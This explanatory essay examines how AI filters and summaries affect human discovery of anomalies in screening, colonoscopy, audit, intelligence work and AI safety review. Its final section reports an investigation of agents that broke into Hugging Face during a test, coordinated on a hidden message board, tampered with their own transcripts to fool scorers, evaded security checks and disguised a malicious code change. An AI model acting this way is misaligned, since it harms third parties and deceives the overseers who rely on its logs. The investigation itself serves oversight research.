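A large randomised trial found that AI support improved ordinary screening, although the laboratory results might suggest that AI marks make screening worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports on the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

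Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. It also reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. These large gains come from ordinary screening rather than a set of images that researchers had filled with AI mistakes.

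The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, which is what the researchers had set out to test.

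MASAI and the study by Taib and colleagues can both be right, because a good tool can make readers worse on the cancers it misses and still save lives. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers in ordinary screening, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points. This lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset. In the test by Taib and colleagues, the software missed 35% of the cancers, so the harm was much easier to see.

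This arithmetic doesn't apply to findings the software was never designed to mark. A mammogram can also show calcium in the arteries, which is associated with heart disease. Software built to detect only breast cancer never marks this calcium, so no gain offsets any loss of attention. Every outcome that Gommers and colleagues report concerns breast cancer. Their figures would have been the same if the radiologists with AI support had noticed twice as many signs of heart disease as the others, or half as many.

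Either result is plausible. Radiologists who spend less time on routine readings might look more carefully at the images they do read. But the AI group also had fewer second readings, and so fewer chances to notice something unexpected. If each radiologist independently had a 30% chance of noticing a given sign of heart disease, at least one of two would notice it 51% of the time. Removing one reader would lower that to 30%, even if the marks had no effect on anyone's attention.

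No published study appears to have counted incidental findings, meaning abnormalities unrelated to the purpose of a scan, with and without AI in use. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by taking scans from a trial like MASAI, having a separate panel examine a random sample for everything except breast cancer, and checking how many of the panel's findings the original radiologists had mentioned with and without AI. The scans would need to be a kind on which radiologists normally report incidental findings, because if hardly anyone mentions them in either group, researchers could learn nothing about attention from the comparison.

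## Familiarity: what reviewers lose when they stop reading raw records

If marks and alerts only redirect attention, their effect should end when somebody switches them off. Filtering could also cause a slower loss that remains afterwards. People recognise an anomaly by comparing it with what they think is normal, and they learn what is normal largely by reading ordinary records, which an AI filter removes.

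### How a reader learns what is normal

Whether an auditor finds it odd that an employee approved their own expense claim depends on what she has seen before. If she has read 300 other claims, picked roughly at random, and all of them had a separate approver, she can be 95% confident that self-approval happens in fewer than 1% of claims. At a rate of 1%, she would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After 20 such claims, she could rule out only rates above about 14%. Auditors don't do this calculation as they read, but one who has read 300 claims can judge whether self-approval is unusual much better than one who has read 20.

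A filter can also distort the auditor's idea of what is normal. Say 50 of 10,000 claims (0.5%) are self-approved. A filter for duplicate claims passes on 200, and 20 of those are self-approved because the same careless department causes both problems. If the auditor reads only these 200, she sees self-approval in 10% of claims and may reasonably assume that the company allows it.

A computer could count the self-approved claims in the whole ledger in seconds, far more accurately than she could from memory. But someone has to request the count, and an auditor has no reason to do that unless something surprises her.

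Long experience doesn't guarantee this kind of surprise. In the experiment by Kates and colleagues, senior doctors were not significantly better than trainees at noticing an eye examination in a report on a body scan. How people used the records they read may matter more than the number of records.

### Bainbridge's control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people watched for faults. She wrote that operators who control a process by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at for that job, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. By the same logic, an auditor who opens 300 claims only to tick a box may learn little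 about them.

Bainbridge described two things that operators lose. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which develops only through use and feedback and becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. The other is a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators who worked by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An auditor with 20 years' experience could keep most of her long-term knowledge and still have no picture of this year's ledger if she relied on a filter instead of reading it.

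People step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, yet by then they have had little practice for a long time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Training can't cover every fault, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows about. She also reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, which later generations would not have.

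Her paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, and plant operators face more time pressure than auditors. An operator may have minutes to understand a failing process, while an auditor can spend a week reading the surrounding records if she notices something strange.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

To test for a lasting loss, researchers have to take the AI away and compare people's performance with what it was before they had it. Doctors have done this in colonoscopy, in which they pass a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

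Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The main comparison was between examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and those done without it in the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 examinations with the tool in place. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

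Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4% of 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very serious. On days with AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than on days without it but no higher than before the tool arrived.

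Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. If they are right, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the tool has already worsened performance on the non-AI days. An audit department that tests its filter by switching it off for a week could make the same mistake, so it would need a measurement from before it introduced the filter.

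Workload is one rival explanation. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the busier schedule could have left doctors with less time or more fatigue. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

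There is some evidence against fatigue as the explanation. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Without AI, doctors found adenomas about as often in their first three procedures of the day (39.4%) as in later ones (40.9%). With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. However, this compares procedures within a day, so it doesn't rule out fatigue that builds up over three busy months.

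A change in case mix, the kinds of patients who came in, is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the two groups could have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

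The average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the doctors. If doctors were searching less carefully, this average should have fallen, because they would miss some adenomas in patients who have several. It was 1.91 before and 1.92 after, although the samples are too small to be conclusive. The detection rate also fell most in the clinics where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to move back towards the average.

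### Studies that found no lasting loss

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a looser measure than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test. The table gives the detection rates in both studies.

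| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after the tool's arrival or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The small drop among the experienced Norwegian doctors could easily be due to chance. The less experienced ones improved with AI, and after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

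Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit. That would not help an audit team, which has no plans to stop using its filter.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it, much like the Polish ones. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the same researchers, suggests that some of what doctors learned with AI may have carried over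 to their work without it. But doctors can also improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss. The Norwegian trial progressed slowly, so it has the same problem, especially with its less experienced doctors.

Bainbridge's worry about later generations also has no support here so far. In a study of only six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies.

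Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors keep using the tool. *Augmentation or erosion*, which searched the medical literature up to August 2026, cites only the Polish study as evidence that doctors' unaided performance fell after they had used AI.

None of these studies measured unprompted discovery, and no study appears to have done so among auditors or safety researchers who had worked with an AI filter for months. The doctors were looking for adenomas throughout. They also saw the whole bowel when they used AI, so they still got practice looking at healthy tissue. A reader whose AI filter holds back 95% of transcripts loses most of their practice with ordinary ones. The colonoscopy results could understate how filtering affects a person's sense of what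 is normal.

### What people learn from summaries

Summaries remove more of the raw material than marks on a screen do, and there is better evidence on what people learn from summaries. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as vegetable gardening, from either a language model's synthesis or ordinary web search, then wrote advice for someone else.

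People who learned from the AI synthesis reported shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Adding live web links to the summary did not remove the difference, according to the Stanford summary of the paper. The synthesis users also felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The evaluators' ratings matter most, because the learners' own reports could reflect a belief that easy work teaches little. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

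Melumad and Yun argue that people who search the web gain deeper knowledge because they have to find sources and put them together themselves. This resembles Bainbridge's claim that knowledge develops only through use. In an earlier experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. The students who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort but researched the topic in less depth.

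If the same holds for intelligence analysts, one who has followed a region through AI summaries may know the main events but less of the background that would make a new report look odd. However, these experiments did not test whether participants could spot anything odd. The participants were also beginners who spent a short time on a topic, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. An analyst who has to defend her conclusions has more reason to investigate further.

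### Where the saved time goes

A reviewer who reads less routine material could use the time to read the rest more closely. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". With AI detecting polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They compare this shift with the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it harmful only if institutions let the unaided skills they still need disappear.

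The comparison with calculators has a weakness. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* accepts that calculators freed time for more complex work, but points out that they follow transparent, precise rules and that people use language models for the complex work itself. An auditor who stops reading contracts may lose the main way she learned what an ordinary contract looks like, whereas she loses little that helps her notice fraud when she stops adding up columns.

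The argument also depends on AI saving time. AI made colonoscopies slightly longer, and both groups of Norwegian doctors took longer to inspect the bowel while it was on. In the MASAI trial of screening mammography, AI greatly reduced the amount of reading, but the published results do not show what the radiologists did with the time saved.

AI search tools save people time in experiments, but there is little sign that people spend that time on checking. Participants who used AI search in a study by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) finished faster and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as other participants' when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. *Study shows AI summaries kill motivation to check sources* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that people in Melumad and Yun's experiments who got a summary with links had little motivation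 to open the sources. Neither group had much to gain from reading further, since their goal was to finish the task.

People may behave differently outside the laboratory. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) examines how people move between language models, search engines and websites in everyday use, and describes evidence linking language models with more individual exploration. This suggests that users who choose their own questions do not always stop at the first answer. However, curious people may be more eager to try language models, and visiting a wider range of websites is not the same as reading one record closely. An auditor with a fixed plan and a shrinking budget also has less freedom to explore, and her manager may fill the saved hours with another audit.

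## Exception lists in financial audit and intelligence analysis

The medical software in most of these experiments looked for one known disease. Audit software often looks for anything unusual in a company's accounts. It can find problems that nobody listed in advance, and it checks far more entries than any auditor could read. But an auditor who works through its results sees mainly what the software counts as unusual.

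### From ledger to exception list

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, has worked through a hypothetical example of such a tool. In the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a firm tests a retailer's journals, the entries that record amounts in the accounts of its ledger:

1. The auditors load the whole ledger, after checking that it is complete and shows who posted each entry, when, for how much, to which accounts and with what description.
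2. A set of rules passes or fails each entry. One rule, for example, picks out unusual combinations of accounts.
3. A model scores each entry by how unusual it is compared with the rest.
4. The tool combines these results and puts every entry above a certain level of risk on a list of exceptions.
5. The auditors investigate the entries on the list.

Other tools rank the entries instead.

The firm can choose between two kinds of model, both of which use the company's own books as the baseline for what is normal. One looks for statistical outliers in the ledger. The other is a neural network that learns patterns from current and past entries, then flags entries that depart from them.

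Large firms already use tools like this. KPMG's tool scores millions of entries, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), and Deloitte uses AI to review board minutes and complex contracts.

Even before AI, auditors left most entries unread. To find suspicious journals, they often filtered the ledger with rules, such as picking entries posted at certain times, so they already worked from a list of exceptions. In the FRC example, the new tool usually lists about as many journals as the old method did, or fewer. Replacing the rules with a model therefore shouldn't reduce unprompted discovery much. For invoices and contracts, auditors more often drew a sample and read the documents behind each entry. Replacing that sample could reduce unprompted discovery more, because the sample may include entries that look ordinary.

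### A fraud that looks normal

A hypothetical company has 120,000 ledger entries a year and two frauds. In the first, the finance director adds £900,000 to revenue with a single entry at 11.40 pm on New Year's Eve. In the second, a site manager pays his brother-in-law's firm £3,260 a month to clean a warehouse that has stood empty for years. The payment goes through on the same day every month, to the cleaning account, with the usual approval.

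The table shows the chance that an auditor examines at least one fraudulent entry, assuming that the cleaning account has 600 entries a year.

| | Random sample of 60 from the whole ledger | Random sample of 60 from the cleaning account | Exception list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large entry on New Year's Eve | 0.05% | 0% | Very high |
| Twelve false cleaning payments | 0.6% | 72% | Low |

The exception list is far better at finding the first fraud. It will probably miss the second, because the same payment appears in the model's data every month. If the scheme began before the data did, the fraudulent payments are part of the model's baseline for normal activity.

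The FRC similarly warns that a tool that looks only for unusual entries may miss transactions that somebody consistently posts to unusual accounts. The firm in its example therefore runs the rules alongside the model. The rules help with any pattern the firm's specialists have thought of, but no obvious rule would pick out a modest monthly cleaning bill.

A sample from the whole ledger would almost certainly miss the cleaning payments too. A sample from the cleaning account would probably include one, but the auditor would have to choose that account, open the invoice, notice the address and know that the warehouse was empty. An external auditor might also reasonably decide that £39,000 a year is too little to affect the company's published accounts, though an internal auditor would care about it.

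An AI tool with both sets of records might find this fraud in seconds if someone asked it to compare cleaning bills with electricity use at each site, or if it made that comparison unprompted.

An exception list can lead auditors to a problem outside it. In the FRC example, the tool flags a group of journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description, posted at that time. The auditors check the values and find that they are correct. This makes them suspicious of the other journals with the same description, which the tool had not flagged, and they discover that someone had recorded those descriptions wrongly, although the transactions were genuine.

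The auditors found it because the firm required them to work out why each flag made sense and the tool showed which features had caused the flag. If the tool had only listed suspicious entries, they could have confirmed the values and moved on. The example is fictional, so it illustrates a good procedure but doesn't show how often real auditors under deadline would follow it.

### How auditors respond to their tools

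Experiments have found that auditors rely both too much and too little on decision aids. Two older experiments tested paper checklists, which resemble a query because someone chooses the warning signs in advance.

In 1989, Karen Pincus had auditors judge the risk of fraud in a case, with or without a questionnaire about warning signs. Auditors with the questionnaire considered a wider range of signs, but when the case involved fraud, those without it judged the risk better. Similarly, Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright reported in 2004 that auditors who used a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors who started from a standard audit programme also designed less effective tests for fraud than those who started without one.

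One possible explanation is that a long list of reassuring answers makes a few alarming ones seem less important. An AI summary that covers 30 risk factors and finds 27 of them satisfactory could have the same effect. However, these experiments measured how auditors judged risk and planned their work, so they are only indirect evidence about whether auditors notice something that isn't on the list.

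Benjamin Commerford and colleagues found in a 2022 experiment that auditors relied too little on AI. They gave auditors evidence that contradicted a complex estimate by a company's management, and told some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Auditors who believed it came from AI proposed smaller corrections to management's figure, especially when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

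An AI filter can therefore flag a real problem that the auditor then dismisses because she gives the company's explanation more weight than the filter's warning. This distrust doesn't restore unprompted discovery either, because dismissing a flag saves her an investigation but gives her no reason to read unflagged entries.

None of these experiments gave auditors a list of AI exceptions and counted the problems they noticed outside it.

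### What audit regulators have found and advised

Audit firms have little evidence on whether their tools help. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, and found that none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. The review is based on answers from 2024, so firms may have improved since.

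In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on language models and AI agents, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the first from any audit regulator. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) includes an example very close to the problem of unprompted discovery. A tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises only the parts that do. The tool works as its designers intended, but an auditor mistakes its output for a summary of the whole contracts and so never looks for other obligations that the company should have set money aside for.

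The same guidance describes a hypothetical tool for summarising board minutes. The model summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and then combines the two. The model is instructed to include information when it is unsure whether it is relevant. The firm still requires auditors to read the minutes themselves, because it doubts that current models are reliable enough without this check. The tool directs auditors' attention but doesn't remove any raw records, so it probably saves little reading time.

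In another example, the FRC accepts auditors reading much less. A tool scores customer contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as bonuses, refunds or unusually long terms, and auditors test the contracts above a threshold. They don't have to check the tool's score for each contract, though they should watch for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected. This advice is sensible, but an auditor who reads only the selected contracts will have few chances to see such signs.

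This difference follows from the FRC view that firms should consider the risk of the audit as a whole. A firm may accept more mistakes from an AI tool if the audit is still less likely to miss a serious misstatement than it would be with another method. According to the guidance, a procedure that covers every item may also provide weaker evidence about each one than traditional detailed testing. Neither checking all 5,000 contracts for 20 warning signs nor reading 50 of them closely is always better.

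The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has made more general statements. George Botic, then its acting chair, gave his personal views in a December 2025 speech, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*. He said that analysing entire populations of data can significantly reduce the risk of missing irregularities, but warned that AI might weaken auditors' professional scepticism, their habit of questioning evidence. He supported this concern with academic work, including a study of students writing essays with AI, but cited no measurements of how audits had changed.

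Botic also told students that junior auditors may be the only people in their firm who see certain important documents. If a firm gives those documents to an AI filter instead, they might have no human reader. Even an inexperienced, bored junior auditor can ask a colleague why a supplier's address is a private house.

His successor, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a board member, said audit firms needed clear principles for using AI responsibly. Six months later, people were still asking the regulator, in dozens of letters, to put AI near the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

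### How frauds first come to light

The best-known figures on how organisations discover fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys fraud examiners every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
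| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| By accident | 4% |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Other, including surveillance, police and confessions | 10% |

Slightly more of these frauds came to light by accident than through automated monitoring, only partly because many organisations had no such monitoring. About 49% of the victims used proactive data monitoring or analysis when the fraud took place. Even if every automated discovery happened in those organisations, monitoring would have been the first to detect only about 6% of their frauds.

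Employees supplied 55% of the tips, which uncovered roughly 24% of all the frauds in the survey. The survey does not show how they became suspicious. Some may have stumbled on a strange payment, while others may have heard a rumour or had a grudge. But employees often know things the ledger doesn't show. In the invented cleaning fraud, anyone who drives past the warehouse every day can see that it's empty. Fraud examiners reported that 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, although such signs are easier to recognise after an investigation.

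These figures have serious limits as evidence about AI filters. Each examiner described only the largest fraud they had investigated and closed between January 2024 and September 2025. If software blocks a false payment on the first day, the loss may be too small for the case to qualify, so the survey could greatly understate what automated monitoring achieves. The survey also omits undiscovered frauds, many of which may look normal in the ledger. Internal auditors made up 22% of respondents and external auditors only 2%, which could inflate internal audit's share and reduce external audit's.

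The ACFE data contain some evidence in favour of monitoring. Frauds found by automated monitoring had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 months for those found through tips. Proactive monitoring was also among the four controls associated with the largest reductions in losses and duration. But organisations with good monitoring may simply be better run, and software may find the kinds of fraud that show up early in the data.

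The survey shows that tips are the leading source of the large cases that fraud examiners investigate, as they have been in every edition since 1996. It can't establish what share of all frauds tips uncover, or show that people detect fraud better than AI. Still, an audit department that buys an AI filter and neglects its hotline could easily lose more discoveries than it gains. Hotlines and filters also work well together. After a tip about an empty warehouse, for example, an auditor knows what to search for and can use the filter to find every payment connected with it.

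### AI triage in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies decide which places to photograph and which communications to intercept before any analyst or filter sees a record, so analysts have no equivalent of a complete ledger. AI then helps with triage, sorting the collected material by how urgently someone should read it.

Agencies have disclosed some of these tools. In 2024 the Associated Press described Osiris, a CIA system that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using. It summarised public and commercially available material, and analysts could ask a chatbot for more detail. Such tools have since become more central to analysts' work, as shown by the CIA's plan to put AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms.

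There is little public evidence on how much analysts rely on these systems. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied the question for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. In 2024 they concluded that AI was valuable for assessing intelligence but could add to the uncertainty already in it. They based this on interviews with people who knew the field, so their findings are informed opinion more than a measurement of what analysts miss.

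In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured how much members of the public relied on AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more made more balanced judgements. This fits the mixed results for auditors, and suggests that a short training course on an AI filter could make some analysts trust it too much. But professional analysts have more to lose from a mistake, and identifying an aircraft is a narrower task than noticing a threat nobody expected.

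### Failures of warning before AI

Detailed official inquiries into several intelligence failures that did not involve AI show that analysts lost important evidence at each step where an AI filter might now be used.

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix noticed that a surprising number of people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona. His observation was close to an unprompted discovery. He wrote a memo suggesting that the bureau check flight schools across the country, but the 9/11 Commission found that the headquarters managers he addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks.

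A modern AI filter might have helped by connecting the memo with the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui the following month, after staff at a Minnesota flight school became suspicious of him. Or it might have ranked the memo low, since the memo described no specific plot and named no target. The outcome would have depended on what the managers had set the filter to treat as urgent.

Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts received many reports of Egyptian and Syrian forces massing near Israel's borders. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure to anticipate the attack, traced much of it to a belief among military intelligence officers that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The officers therefore interpreted the preparations as exercises or defensive moves. If officers with that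 belief had written the queries for an AI filter, the filter could have found every report on Egypt's aircraft purchases and ranked reports about bridging equipment much lower.

The mistaken US judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003 began with poor intelligence collection. A presidential commission found in 2005 that agencies had gathered very little good information and that analysts were too attached to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions. Better triage of the existing reports could not have supplied the missing evidence, though it might have made the gaps more obvious.

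The commission also criticised the short daily reports sent to senior officials. Their striking headlines and constant repetition made it seem that many sources agreed, when there were very few. An AI system that summarises each report separately could easily create the same impression. If five agencies repeat a claim from one informant, an official may read five accurate summaries and assume that five people saw the weapons.

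## AI safety researchers reading agent transcripts with AI help

AI safety researchers usually have more complete records than intelligence analysts do, because an agent's transcript should contain evidence of anything that went wrong during a run. But agents can now work for days, and nobody has time to read everything they produce.

### Why researchers delegate the reading

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. AI models could process the same text in under seven minutes at the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI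 eventually allowed the researchers.

Smaller tests also produce too much to read. After an incident in the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to review 122 runs of a single exercise. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* puts the total at 212,840 messages, which would take one person nearly 600 hours to read at ten seconds each. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for agents that cheated in its tests, it judged that people could not feasibly read every transcript and used language models as reviewers.

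### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated what the agents in the Hugging Face incident did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

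OpenAI gave the three researchers the transcripts and a copy of the message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid their actions. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then did most of the reading, in three stages:

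1. For each behaviour the researchers wanted to find, such as deceiving humans, the model went through every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of them in context, and wrote a report with its conclusions and best examples.
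3. The researchers read the reports and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The process therefore worked as an AI filter. The researchers ran twelve of these sweeps over all the transcripts, and the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers also read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, though the agents had usually picked out those parts.

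### What the AI analysis missed

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check of random messages showed that these contained about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and a little over 90% of the activity.

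The AI agents also overlooked evidence in the transcripts they did have. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, so that the log showed false results for some commands. The researchers discovered this during follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which found it in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the new sweep still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

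The wording of the earlier queries may be part of the reason. One sweep searched specifically for deception of humans, whereas the agents were trying to fool the program they thought would score their work. A person looking for deception would probably have considered a falsified log relevant no matter whom it was meant to fool.

However, a search sometimes turned up something the researchers were not looking for. One search for places where agents communicated outside the main message board missed one of them. A different search, for agents trying to delete or change messages, found it.

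Other findings reached the researchers but were easy to overlook. Wijk and colleagues say that the AI-written reports were long, hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another analysis agent review the case, and it said the first agent's account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

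The researchers saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying. But they suspect that the same tendency gave them too charitable a view of deception by the agents under study, or made those agents' teamwork seem more impressive than it was. As with other omissions, checking each sentence against the record would not reliably correct this.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator, since it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have.

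Ordinary mistakes also went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others. That agent had chosen the name in its own transcript, so someone who read the transcript from the beginning would probably have known what it meant.

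AI reduced an impossible amount of reading, but what remained was still too much for the time available. The researchers say they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the sweeps on large joint projects and team structures, or from the final sweep on how agents evaded security checks. At two minutes a page, a thousand pages take about 33 hours to read, not counting time for checking.

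### What people could have done without AI

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports. But they say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, which is not enough to read two transcripts of two million tokens each. If they chose two at random, they would have about a 14% chance of opening one with known tampering, and they might still not notice it. If they instead read the roughly 63,000 messages on the board that were not files, at ten seconds each, it would take nearly all their time. Many of those messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the transcript of the agent that wrote them.

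Some findings also require searching the whole collection. The sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human produced ten hits, three to six of them genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Reading a few transcripts could not have shown how rare this was.

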